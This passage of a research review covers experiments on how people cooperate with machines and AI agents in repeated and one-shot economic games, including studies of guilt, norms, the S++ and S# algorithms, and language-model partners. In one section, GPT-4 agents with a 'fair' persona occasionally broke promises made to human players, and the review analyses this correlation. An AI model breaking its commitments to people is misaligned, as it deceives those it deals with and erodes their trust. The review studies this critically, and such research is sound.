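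Bazazi and colleagues also asked their 402 British participants to predict the partner's choice in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Participants cooperated 51 percent of the time with humans and 48 percent with AIs, but their reasons for defecting differed. They expected the partner to defect and defected themselves in about 35 percent of decisions with humans and 31 percent with AIs. They expected the partner to cooperate but defected anyway in 15 percent of decisions with humans and 21 percent with AIs. Participants therefore exploited AIs more than humans, but they also distrusted AIs less, which partly offset the effect on overall cooperation.

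The partner's gender label affected cooperation much more than the machine label did. People cooperated 59 percent of the time with partners labelled female and 40 percent with partners labelled male, largely because they expected male partners to defect. This was true for both human and AI partners. Fear of defection can therefore strongly affect how people treat a particular machine, even if it does not explain why they treat machines worse than humans. People cooperated significantly less with AIs than with humans only when the partner was labelled female (55 percent against 62 percent), and they exploited female AIs more than any other kind of partner. The difference in cooperation was one of four comparisons and only just significant, so it needs replication. The machine penalty was concentrated among male participants, as in Jiang and colleagues' much smaller experiment.

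All these predictions concern a single move. In a repeated game, people also have to guess whether the partner will retaliate, so the role of expectations there is still open, even though opening expectations were similar in Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' experiment. In one-shot games, fear of the machine is a poor explanation of the penalty.

### Do people feel less guilty?

For their ninth experiment, Karpus and colleagues designed a game called Reciprocity, in which a player can exploit an act of pure kindness. The first player can end the game or pass the decision to the second player, who can also end it or hand the final choice back. Handing it back is kind because the second player takes a risk and cannot gain more than they would get by stopping. The first player then either splits $2 equally or takes it all.

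After a human partner was kind, 43 percent of first players split the money equally, compared with 22 percent when the kind partner was an AI. Each group had only about 50 people, but the participants had already shown that they expected kindness by letting the game continue. Those who took everything also reported significantly less guilt if the partner was an AI.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, report guilt ratings from the Trust game and Prisoner's Dilemma played in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited a human gave an average rating of 1.5, and those who had exploited an AI gave 0.7. These averages include only people who chose to exploit their partner. Anyone who would have felt terrible about exploiting a human probably cooperated instead, so the 0.8-point difference may understate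 how much guilt protects human partners.

The ratings can't show that guilt causes the difference in behaviour, because participants gave them after learning the outcome, and someone who has just taken all the money has a reason to decide that taking it was acceptable. To test the causal claim, an experimenter would have to change how guilty people expect to feel while keeping the machine's moves and payoffs the same.

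One reason people might feel less guilty towards a machine is that they think it cannot suffer. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) had people play with bots. They found that seeing a bot as able to feel influenced how altruistically people treated it, while seeing it as able to act and take responsibility influenced how much they trusted it. If this is right, people could see a machine as perfectly reliable and still show it little consideration.

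The other reason, which Karpus and colleagues suggested in 2021, is that people may not see a machine's cooperation as a sacrifice. A human who cooperates has resisted the temptation to defect, and the partner may feel bound to do the same. A machine may seem only to have followed its programming, which leaves no sacrifice to repay. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes the resulting obligations as unequal, since people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

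### Does anyone receive the machine's earnings?

Even a very generous person has little reason to cooperate with a machine in a one-shot game if nobody receives the machine's points. In the game with payoffs of 30, 37 and 17, defecting against a cooperative human cuts the pair's total from 60 points to 37. Against a cooperative machine, only the participant's own earnings matter, and defecting raises them from 30 to 37.

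Von Schenk and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying what people learned about their partner's earnings. Of their 1,198 participants, 899 made decisions and the rest only received money. Each decision maker chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which favoured the decision maker. Some just picked a division, while others picked one as the second player in a game where the first player's move could be kind or unkind. Participants saw no results between rounds, so they could not build a relationship with a partner through their choices.

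| What participants learned about the partner | Share choosing the less selfish division |
|---|---|
| A human | 30% |
| A machine whose earnings go to another participant | 24% |
| A machine whose earnings go to its programmer | 24% |
| A machine, with no information about its earnings | 14% |
| A machine that keeps its earnings | 13% |
| A machine whose earnings go to nobody | 9% |

Generosity fell by about 6 points when a machine replaced the human partner but a person still received the money. It fell by 15 to 21 points in the other machine groups. In this experiment, the lack of a known human beneficiary therefore accounts for more than half of the drop in those other groups.

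Von Schenk and colleagues also used the choices to estimate what people would pay to help a partner who was worse off than they were. To raise the partner's payoff by £1, participants would give up about £0.53 for a human, £0.31 for a machine with a human beneficiary, and roughly nothing for the other machines. Participants also reciprocated kind moves by a human, or by a machine with a human beneficiary, by giving more weight to that partner's payoff. They did not do so for a machine without a known beneficiary.

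These results make many older experiments hard to compare. In 132 of the 160 studies that von Schenk and colleagues reviewed, participants were not told what happened to the machine's earnings. In 14, they were told that the machine earned the money, and in five, that nobody did. A person received the money in only nine studies.

Experimenters cannot safely assume that participants who are told nothing about a machine's earnings will guess neutrally. Among von Schenk and colleagues' decision makers who had no information, 42 percent later said they believed the machine's money went unpaid. When another 150 people read the same instructions without playing, only 18 percent believed this. People who could profit from being selfish were apparently more inclined to conclude that selfishness was harmless. Von Schenk and colleagues report that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave participants no information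 about the bot's earnings. Part of the 10-point machine penalty in that study may therefore reflect an assumption that the bot's points were worthless.

But the lack of a beneficiary can't fully explain why people exploit machines. In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some Americans that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and people still readily exploited it in the Trust game. An institution may be too abstract to get much sympathy. However, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found extra exploitation even when the agent acted for a human, and the 6-point drop found by von Schenk and colleagues also remained when a fellow participant received the money.

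### Do people follow a local norm?

If a norm permits people to treat machines worse, bystanders should tolerate that treatment. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) tested this in five studies with 7,917 people, reported in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*. In the main experiment, a helper decided whether to share money with a beneficiary who had none. A punisher could then pay to reduce the earnings of a helper who refused. Another player saw what the helper or the punisher had done and decided how much money to entrust to that player.

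When the beneficiary was human, 86 percent of helpers shared, compared with 59 percent when it was a bot. Among punishers, 48 percent were willing to punish a refusal to share with a human, and 27 percent a refusal to share with a bot. People entrusted 27 percent of their money to a helper who had refused a bot, but only 14 percent to one who had refused a human. Bystanders evidently considered it less bad to refuse a bot. Their judgement is better evidence for a norm than a difference in cooperation alone, although each bystander could have reached it independently by reasoning that the bot had no use for money.

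Makovi and colleagues then told some people that most participants in a similar study thought helpers should share with the bot. This widened the gap in trust between helpers who had shared with a bot and those who had not, from 37 to 46 percentage points. A second experiment, which retested earlier participants after about a year, found no clear effect. Both experiments measured how people judged helpers, so they do not show whether the information would make anyone share more.

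Norms may also differ between countries. Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from 2021. Among second players in the Trust game, 66 percent of the Japanese cooperated with a human and 56 percent with an AI, compared with 75 and 34 percent of the Americans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese cooperated almost equally with humans and AIs (41 and 42 percent).

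The Japanese data do not rule out a machine penalty in Japan. Karpus and colleagues calculate that their study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one they observed there across the two games. The evidence that Japanese participants exploited AIs less than Americans did is stronger, but it comes mainly from the Trust game. The Prisoner's Dilemma results alone don't establish a difference between the countries. The researchers also collected the Japanese data later, in the summer of 2021, and residents of the two countries differ in much more than their norms about machines.

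The comparison supports a link between guilt and restraint. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, against 0.7 for Americans, and they felt about as bad whether the partner was an AI or a human. Second players in Japan had expected somewhat less cooperation from the AI than from a human (70 against 82 percent), which is the opposite of what we would expect if low expectations explain why Americans hold back. The AI's earnings benefited no person in either country, so the lack of a beneficiary is not enough to produce the large American gap everywhere, unless people in Japan were more inclined to imagine someone behind the machine, a possibility that Karpus and colleagues raise.

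An earlier experiment with a repeated game found no such difference between the two countries. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, De Melo and Terada (2019) had 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan each play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner. Participants thought the partner was either a person or an autonomous machine, but everyone played against the same version of Tit-for-Tat, which opened with defection. Each partner had a virtual face that looked typically American or typically Japanese.

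De Melo and Terada found that people cooperated in 41 percent of rounds with a supposed human and 34 percent with a machine when the partner's face suggested a different culture from their own. When the face suggested the same culture, there was essentially no gap. The researchers conclude that people treat machines as outsiders by default and that a shared culture can offset this. But they analysed the same-culture and different-culture pairs separately, and the standard errors suggest that the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

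The facial expressions had a larger effect. Some partners looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the participant, while others did the reverse. People cooperated in about 45 percent of rounds with the first type and 29 percent with the second, although both types chose their moves by the same rule. In pairs from different cultures, the gap between cooperation with humans and with machines was no longer significant when the partner showed the cooperative expressions.

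This result partly supports the expectation explanation, because an expression of regret after exploitation suggests that the partner will cooperate in future. It also fits the guilt explanation, since a machine that shows regret may seem more capable of feeling. De Melo and Terada's view of machines as outsiders fits less well with the American data from 2021. Research on human groups indicates that people cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, but Karpus and colleagues' participants expected as much cooperation from the AI as from a human.

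### What should help after a defection?

If fear keeps a person from cooperating again after the machine defects, a believable reassurance should help. With payoffs of 30, 37 and 17 and a continuation probability of 0.8, the break-even belief is 27 percent, so a promise that raises the person's confidence in the partner from 20 to 40 percent should change the decision.

Reassurance should do much less for someone who already expects the machine to cooperate and feels they owe it nothing. It could even backfire if the machine promises to cooperate whatever happens, because this person can then expect to earn 37 points a round by defecting. A promise to cooperate for as long as the other player does would reassure a fearful partner without inviting exploitation, provided the machine retaliates when the other player defects.

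If people exploit machines more readily than humans because they feel little guilt about it, a complaint about unfairness after a defection should work less well from a machine than from a human. It might work better from a machine that seemed able to feel, or in places where people feel as guilty about exploiting machines as about exploiting humans. If people defect because they think nobody loses, it should help for the machine to name the person who bears the loss. If they are following a norm, it should help to tell them that most others think they should cooperate with machines.

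A warning of retaliation does not depend on these feelings or beliefs about what people owe machines, because it appeals to the person's own earnings. People may also accept such warnings from a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found that people apply different norms to machines that divide resources but do not object to machines enforcing norms. In Makovi and colleagues' 2025 experiment with a common pool, combining rewards and punishments removed the machine penalty, though neither did so alone.

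Fear may also matter more after a defection. Nearly all the expectations in these experiments are about a machine that has not yet defected. Once it has, even people who trusted it at first have good reason to worry. An apology might then restore the cooperation lost after the defection, but people might still cooperate less with machines than with humans, as they did at the start.

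## How much depends on the way the machine plays?

The way a machine plays can restore some of the cooperation lost when people are told it is a machine, or reduce cooperation further if a sensible plan looks hostile to them. S++, the learning program in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, has had both effects. It drew slightly more cooperation than human partners did in their Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a game with several ways to cooperate it often got into damaging conflicts with people.

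### How S++ chooses its moves

S++ computes a set of strategies in advance and learns from experience which one to follow. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) describe the steps in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*.

The program first computes candidate strategies from the payoffs and the history of play. One candidate is the best reply to the partner's past behaviour. Another guarantees the highest payoff the program can get regardless of what the partner does. Others combine an offer with a threat by aiming for a particular pattern of joint play and punishing the partner for departing from it. Some of these patterns are fair, and others favour one player.

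In each round, S++ estimates the potential of every candidate strategy, which is what it could earn per round if the partner went along. It drops every candidate whose potential is below the algorithm's aspiration level, its current target for average payoff, and follows one of the remaining strategies for the round. Over time it moves the aspiration level towards the payoffs it has been getting, and checks whether the chosen strategy meets that target.

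In an invented example using the game with payoffs of 30, 37, 0 and 17, one unfair pattern has the partner always cooperating while S++ defects every third round. S++ would average 32.3 points and the partner 20, which is still more than the 17 each would get from mutual defection. Suppose S++'s aspiration level starts at 32 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new payoff. At first only the unfair pattern passes the filter. If the partner refuses it and both defect for two rounds, the aspiration level drops to 30.5 and then to 29.2, so mutual cooperation, worth 30, also passes. If the partner keeps defecting, the level continues to fall and lets in patterns worth less and less to S++.

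A high starting level makes S++ try the most profitable arrangements first and settle for less only after those fail. Whiting and colleagues credit this mechanism with the program's fast learning. But the filter depends only on what a strategy could earn if the partner went along, not on how likely a wary partner is to do so or on what both players lose in the meantime.

### A profitable plan that people did not follow

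Whiting and colleagues studied the consequences in a game called the Block Dilemma. In each round, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. Every block has a value in cents. Three blocks form a valid set if they all share a colour, all share a shape, or have nothing in common. A player with a valid set earns the blocks' total value, and a player without one loses a quarter of it. The same two players play 15 rounds without knowing in advance how many there will be.

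The most profitable fair arrangement is for one player to take the squares and the other the less valuable triangles, then swap in the next round. But whoever gives up the squares first may never get them back. Players can also settle for more equal sets in every round, which earns them less but requires less trust.

Ten pairs of people played without communicating, and none took turns with the squares. Most settled into the safer arrangement, and participants earned an average of $0.67 a round, compared with $1.08 in another ten pairs who could talk freely. When the researchers paired the program with a copy of itself, the two often took turns without communicating and almost never used the safer arrangement. Pairs of copies were also more likely than pairs of people to end up with one player always taking the squares.

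The researchers then had 45 people play against a robot that ran S#, a version of S++ that can also talk. The robot gave no signals to 12 of them, and only about 25 percent of their rounds ended in cooperation, less than half the rate in the groups that received signals. These 12 could still speak to the robot, and eight proposed taking turns, but only three of those eight pairs ended up doing so. Two participants proposed it and then refused to give up the squares when the robot's turn came. In another pair, the robot ignored the proposal and tried to take the squares for itself.

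These participants could see that they were playing a robot, which might have made them reluctant to cooperate. To test this, Whiting and colleagues repeated the silent human game with ten new participants, whose human partner secretly took whichever blocks the algorithm chose. Cooperation failed in much the same way as with the robot. Fights were significantly more common than between two ordinary players, and participants earned about half as much. The difference in overall cooperation was borderline (p = 0.087).

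The label can't explain this failure, because everyone believed they were playing a person. Whiting and colleagues conclude that the strategy was the main cause, but allow that the robot's identity may have contributed. Their samples are far too small to detect a label effect of 10 percentage points, so the result is compatible with the machine penalty found in larger experiments.

The algorithm lost little from the conflicts. It earned about as much as a human in the same role because it so often took the better set. A developer who tracked only its earnings would not have noticed a problem.

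The contrast with the Prisoner's Dilemma probably arises because people can more easily recognise the program's aim in that game. Mutual cooperation there looks friendly from the first round. In the Block Dilemma, taking turns may begin with one player grabbing the squares, and a partner who can't ask why has good reason to expect it to happen again.

### Programs that maximise their own points

The imitator that Blonski and colleagues built from recorded human moves played much like a human. Their second program, the optimiser, played differently. It used reinforcement learning, trying out moves and gradually favouring those that earned more. The researchers trained it against the imitator. It based each move on what both players had done in the first round and the latest one, because using those two rounds earned the most in tests.

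The optimiser learned never to cooperate in the first round at continuation probabilities of 0.4 and 0.55, and always to do so at 0.85. This fits a theoretical rule that predicts a switch at 0.583 for these payoffs, where the break-even belief is 50 percent. But only three probabilities were tested, so the optimiser's switching point could be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.85.

Participants knew that they faced a profit-maximising algorithm. At the two lower probabilities, the share who opened with cooperation dropped sharply in the second game, after they had seen how the optimiser played. From the fourth game on, the share was 10 and 8 percent, compared with 26 and 30 percent against the imitator. Participants knew that both partners were machines, so most of this difference must come from how the machines played, although the description "profit-maximising" may have added to it.

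At 0.85 the optimiser had the opposite problem. The table covers all rounds, not just the first of each game.

| Partner at 0.85 | People cooperated | Partner cooperated | People's points per round | Partner's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 60% | 70 | 70 |
| Imitator | 50% | about 53% | 66 | 63 |
| Optimiser | 54% | about 80% | 87 | 56 |

The two machines' cooperation rates follow from the published earnings. Two players earn the same when they make the same move, and their earnings differ by 120 points when one exploits the other. A gap of 31 points a round therefore means that people exploited the optimiser in about 26 more rounds out of every 100 than it exploited them. For the imitator, the difference is about two rounds in every 100.

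The optimiser therefore earned less from people than the program that copied them, although it had outperformed that program in simulations. A likely reason is that the optimiser learned in training how much it could gain by cooperating with players like the imitator, which reproduced how people treat partners they know to be human. The people it then played knew it was a machine and took advantage of it more readily.

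Programs trained against each other can learn to play in ways that suit people even less. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learning programs with pairs of people in the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. A Q-learning program keeps a table estimating the long-run value of each move after each possible outcome of the previous round. After every move, it updates the matching estimate using the points it just earned and the estimated value of what comes next. It usually makes the move with the higher estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often as training goes on.

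The researchers used 12 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all 12, and significantly more in eight. In one combination, people cooperated about 60 percent of the time and the programs less than 1 percent. Programs that explored far more during training cooperated more than people only where cooperation was most profitable, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

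Even when people and programs both cooperated often, they followed different rules. People mostly used Tit-for-Tat or Grim Trigger. The programs often learned Win-Stay, Lose-Shift or a rule the researchers call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only after a round in which both players defected. Two programs using win-shift, lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

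No person played against these programs, but their rules show what would happen. Suppose a person plays Tit-for-Tat against win-shift, lose-shift, starting just after both have defected. The program cooperates while the person defects, then the person cooperates while the program defects, and then both defect again. As this cycle repeats, each side cooperates once every three rounds, but never in the same round. With the experiment's most generous payoffs, each earns an average of 29 points a round, compared with 48 for mutual cooperation. Someone who always cooperates earns even less, because the program exploits them every time. Someone who always defects averages 37.5, so people who played against such a machine would learn to defect.

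These habits depend heavily on how the programs are trained. When Kasberger and colleagues rotated the programs among groups of ten, as laboratories do with people, win-shift, lose-shift disappeared and Grim Trigger became the main cooperative rule. Cooperation also fell below 10 percent in all but the two most favourable combinations.

### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

Researchers can change how a language model behaves by describing a different character to it. Wang and colleagues recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities and had each play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, either with other students or with GPT-4 agents. In half of the groups, the researchers truthfully told participants whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". In the other half, they said only that partners could be either. Before each choice, both players sent two free-text messages.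 Participants had a new partner every round, so the experiment did not include lasting relationships.

The agents differed only in their assigned persona. The selfish agent was told to value its own points, the cooperative agent to value the joint total, and the fair agent to balance the two while putting its own interest slightly first. The researchers never told any agent to cooperate, make a promise or break one. The table shows the results for participants who knew what they were playing.

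| Agent's persona | How the agent played | People's cooperation compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Mostly cooperated, occasionally broke a promise | No significant difference (0.11 standard deviations) |
| Cooperative | Cooperated consistently and kept its promises | Lower by 0.52 standard deviations |
| Selfish | Mostly defected and often broke promises | Lower by 0.97 standard deviations |

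Only the fair agents matched human partners. The main results were the same among participants who were not told what their partners were. With about 144 people in each group, the data do not rule out a true difference between fair agents and humans of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

Participants cooperated as much with fair agents as with humans, but they treated the two differently. They agreed to cooperate more often with fair agents than with one another, but also broke those agreements more often. They also rated the fair agents as more cooperative, fair and trustworthy than human partners. If those ratings reflect how the agents behaved, people needed better treatment from a machine to cooperate with it as much as with a person. The agents' good conduct may therefore have hidden some remaining reluctance towards machines.

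The result for cooperative agents is harder to explain by distrust. Participants rated these agents, too, as more trustworthy and likeable than humans, and rated their messages above those of the fair agents, but cooperated with them less. When asked what other participants had done, some expected people to return the agents' cooperation and others expected them to exploit it. With fair agents, participants expected more cooperation from each other than people in the all-human group did. Beliefs about what others did were the strongest correlate of a participant's own cooperation.

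Wang and colleagues also related each participant's cooperation to how often the agents broke their promises. According to the published coefficients, cooperation was highest when agents broke about 18 percent of their promises and lowest when they broke about 90 percent. But the analysis combines all three personas. The agents that broke the fewest promises were largely cooperative ones, those near 18 percent were largely fair ones, and those that broke the most were largely selfish ones. Anything else that made fair agents more effective, such as what they wrote, would produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational, and the findings don't show that a machine should break an occasional promise. Testing that would require an experiment that varies only the rate of broken promises and keeps the persona and messages the same.

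The paper's explanation is that fair agents, like people, are willing to cooperate but ready to stop if others don't. Annotators who read the agents' reasoning found that fair agents broke agreements mainly to avoid risk or unequal outcomes. This explanation is plausible, but fear of retaliation can't be the mechanism, because no participant would meet the same agent again.

### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

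An early, much-cited result suggested that language models would be harsh partners. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds with a scripted partner that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. The number of rounds was known, so permanent defection was also the rational choice under standard game theory. GPT-4 did cooperate again when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

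In a separate test, 195 people played GPT-4 without knowing whether their partner was human. Mutual cooperation was slightly more common when the researchers had GPT-4 predict the person's move before choosing its own. The team submitted this work in December 2023, and newer models play differently.

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in 20-round games with scripted partners. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. An exploitative partner often took advantage of the model and cooperated just enough to keep it engaged. The models cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with the generous partner and 18 percent with the exploitative one. They differed most in the last round with a generous partner, when Claude always cooperated and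 GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if it had been told good things about the partner, and otherwise its choice varied.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how 25 models responded to their partner's previous move in ten-round games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after the partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent after a defection. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 84 and 0.3 percent. Affonso describes the Gemini models as grudge-holders, but these figures can't establish that, because Tit-for-Tat, which holds no grudge, also defects every time the partner has just defected. A grudge would show only after the partner had gone back to cooperating. The estimates for the most advanced models are also rough, since each played every combination of game and opponent only once.

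Two other studies come closer to measuring forgiveness. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents with neutral instructions returned to cooperation after 9 percent of mutual defections when they could not exchange messages and after 22 percent when they could. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports how often agents that had been exploited defected after a stage in which players could apologise or pay compensation. GPT-5.5 agents defected in 2 of 60 cases, Claude agents in 28, Gemini agents in 39 and Mistral agents in 59. These differences partly reflect compensation, which GPT-5.5 agents almost always paid after exploiting a partner and Gemini agents usually did not.

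Language models therefore don't all play the same way. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But in Affonso's data, overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It also changed between versions, falling from 50 to 1.5 percent over successive releases of OpenAI's small models and rising from 8 to 57 percent among Google's Flash models. A supplier who had learned how a buyer's agent behaves might have to relearn it after a software update.

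Unlike Anwar and Georgalos' experiment with GPT-5.2, these 2026 tests had no human players. They show what kind of partner people would meet, but not how people would respond to it.

### Does kindness invite exploitation?

The machine's strategy should matter to a player who cares only about points. With payoffs of 30, 37, 0 and 17 and a continuation probability of 0.8, always defecting against an unconditional cooperator earns an expected 37 / 0.2 = 185 points. Mutual cooperation earns 150, and always defecting against Tit-for-Tat earns 105.

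People's behaviour also suggests that unconditional kindness invites exploitation. They took advantage of Blonski and colleagues' optimiser far more than it took advantage of them, and they cooperated less with Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents than with human partners. Many people still returned the kindness. Neither experiment isolates the effect of unconditional kindness, because the optimiser defected in about a fifth of rounds and the cooperative agents wrote different messages from the fair ones. The evidence is good enough to expect some exploitation of a machine that never retaliates, but not to estimate how much.

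The imitator's results suggest that conditional play protects the machine. The imitator answered defection roughly as people do, and people's net exploitation of it was small. But this did not make people more cooperative. They cooperated in 50 percent of rounds with the imitator, 54 percent with the more lenient optimiser and 60 percent with one another.

The outcome also depends on how strictly the machine retaliates. A machine that never forgives a defection, like GPT-4 in the early tests, leaves both players with 17 points a round when they could have 30. A machine that punishes a defection and then accepts a return to cooperation avoids that loss, provided the other player understands why it was punished. The people in the silent Block Dilemma often had no way to tell whether the machine was retaliating, bullying them or offering to take turns.

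## Does conversation raise cooperation with a machine?

People cooperate much more with a machine when they can talk to it first. In the most informative experiment so far, people who knew their partner was a language model cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without chat and 84 percent with one chat before each game. It is less clear whether talk removes the machine penalty, because the experiment had no human pairs who played without chat. The experiment also provides little evidence about repair after a machine defects, because the machine rarely defected first.

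### What talk does between people

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation between people. The average effect was large, at 1.01 standard deviations. It was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and the written figure is the fairer benchmark for a chatbot. In a single yes-or-no choice where about half of people would cooperate, 0.46 standard deviations is roughly 23 percentage points. Talking during a repeated game did not help significantly more or less than talking before it.

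*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), a newer and much larger meta-analysis, compared nine features of such games. The two that raised cooperation most were communication and the use of rewards and punishments.

*Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) provides the closest human benchmark for the chatbot experiment. Its participants played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8. Some pairs could not talk, some chatted once before the first round, and some chatted before every round.

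The game was also noisy. Each move had a 10 percent chance of registering as its opposite, and payoffs depended on the registered moves. Even if both players always cooperated, at least one would appear to have defected in 19 percent of rounds (1 − 0.9²). Some participants could see what their partner had chosen, while others saw only the registered move.

One chat before play greatly raised cooperation at the start of a game in all these conditions. Cooperation then stayed high when players could see each other's real choices, but when they could not, it declined quickly unless they could chat before every round. In the working paper, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) also report that talk made people slower to retaliate and more willing to cooperate again. Many participants used the chat to report truthfully what they had seen, which lets a pair work out whether an apparent defection was real.

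### A program that announces its plans

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) introduced S#, a version of S++ that can talk. In an earlier study by the same team, silent S++ and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds.

S# attaches a simple flow chart to each of S++'s candidate strategies, and every event in the game triggers a set phrase, so S# doesn't compose sentences itself. For a strategy that offers steady mutual cooperation and punishes departures from it, the phrases work as follows.

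| Event | What the message conveys |
|---|---|
| The strategy starts | The plan S# expects both players to follow, with a threat to punish any departure |
| The partner follows the plan | Praise |
| The partner departs from the plan | Dissatisfaction |
| The partner has profited from departing | A warning that punishment will follow |
| The punishment is under way | Pleasure at the partner's losses |
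| The punishment is over | Forgiveness, and then the plan again |

S# punishes a partner who departs from the plan until they have earned less since departing than they would have by keeping to it. With payoffs of 30, 37, 17 and 0, a partner who defects once earns 37 points instead of 30. After one round of punishment they have a total of at most 54 instead of 60, so S# announces forgiveness and returns to its offer.

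S#'s phrases come from the strategy it is following, so it usually does what it announces. When the partner suggests a plan, S# chooses only among the candidate strategies that fit the plan, provided at least one could meet its target payoff. A partner could abuse this by repeatedly proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to proposals from partners who don't follow their own. It also stops sending messages when a partner keeps ignoring its suggestions.

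In the final study, 66 volunteers played the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other repeated games with each other and with S#. When players could send messages from a fixed list before each round, mutual cooperation doubled, both between two people and between a person and S#. S# sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did, but participants still rated its messages about as useful as a human partner's.

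The doubling reflects listening as well as talking, since S# changes its strategy in response to proposals. An early version that could talk but not listen still did substantially better when it talked than when it was silent, in a block-picking game like Whiting and colleagues'.

But Crandall and colleagues hid the partner's identity, and many participants could not tell S# from a person, so the study did not test the machine penalty. It showed that a program can use talk about as well as people do when its partners don't know what it is. In Whiting and colleagues' experiment with a visible robot, people cooperated much more when the robot sent signals, which suggests that talk can also help a disclosed machine.

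Crandall and colleagues' results also suggest that reliability matters more for cooperation than skill at talking. Two copies of S# that couldn't exchange messages cooperated as often as two people who could. Many people abandoned established mutual cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizeable share broke verbal commitments. The researchers estimate that if human pairs had avoided both mistakes, they could have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# that could talk.

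### Chatting with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos tested GPT-5.2, which could converse freely and which its partners knew was an AI chatbot. They used Dvorak and Fehrler's payoffs, continuation probability and number of games, but removed the noise, so every move registered correctly. The 234 participants played 30 rounds in total, over seven games of unpredictable length. Participants in both the GPT-5.2 and human groups kept the same partner throughout each game. GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier games, so in that sense it was a new partner in each one.

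| Partner and chat | Participants | Laboratory | Time to chat | Participant cooperated | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | Birmingham | None | 49% | 45% |
| AI, one chat per game | 72 | Lancaster | 180 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat every round | 54 | Lancaster | 120 seconds a round | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat every round | 54 | Birmingham | 40 seconds a round | 76% | 69% |

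One chat raised people's cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points. Most of the effect was already present in the first round of a game, when 58 percent of participants cooperated without a chat and about 92 percent cooperated after one. The AI opened with cooperation in about 90 percent or more of games in every group, so the difference came mainly from the participants.

Many participants who played without chat were losing money by defecting. Without chat, GPT-5.2 played much like Tit-for-Tat, against which steady cooperation pays better than steady defection. These participants had to discover this by playing, whereas the AI explained it to those who could chat. In the chat before a game, 98 percent of the AI's contributions stated a rule for how it would play, most often Tit-for-Tat, and 96 percent contained a threat to punish defection. Only 21 percent of the participants' contributions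 stated such a rule.

The chat may therefore have worked largely by telling participants the AI's strategy. A single message saying "I will cooperate as long as you do, and defect after you defect" might have raised cooperation just as much as a conversation. Anwar and Georgalos had no group that only received messages, and they did not measure what participants expected the AI to do. They conclude that being open about an agent's strategy, and following it consistently, may matter more than rich conversation.

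Participants who could not chat also seem to have learned to cooperate more with the AI. The share of rounds in which both they and the AI cooperated rose from 34 percent in the first three games to 52 percent in the last three. By then, the gap between the no-chat and one-chat groups in people's own cooperation had narrowed from 35 to 29 points. It might have narrowed further in a longer experiment.

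With the AI, chatting before every round added less than one point to the effect of a single chat. In the human experiment with noise, it raised cooperation from 79 to 90 percent, according to Anwar and Georgalos's analysis of the data. They suggest that players had little to renegotiate with the AI because it cooperated from the start. Repeated chat may also have added little because there was no noise, and so no accidental defections to clear up. Dvorak and Fehrler likewise found that repeated chat helped much less when players could see each other's real choices.

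Both groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the group that played it without chatting and the human pairs played in Birmingham. The measured effects of chat and of the partner therefore include any difference between the two places. Anwar and Georgalos expect no such difference, because the student populations were similar and the software and instructions were identical. Location is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but it could explain a gap of a few points.

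### Did talk remove the machine penalty?

People who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person (p = 0.051). In the last three games, the difference was 3 points and far from significant. The published p-value for those games implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −7 to 13 points, so experienced players could still be slightly less cooperative with the AI than with a person.

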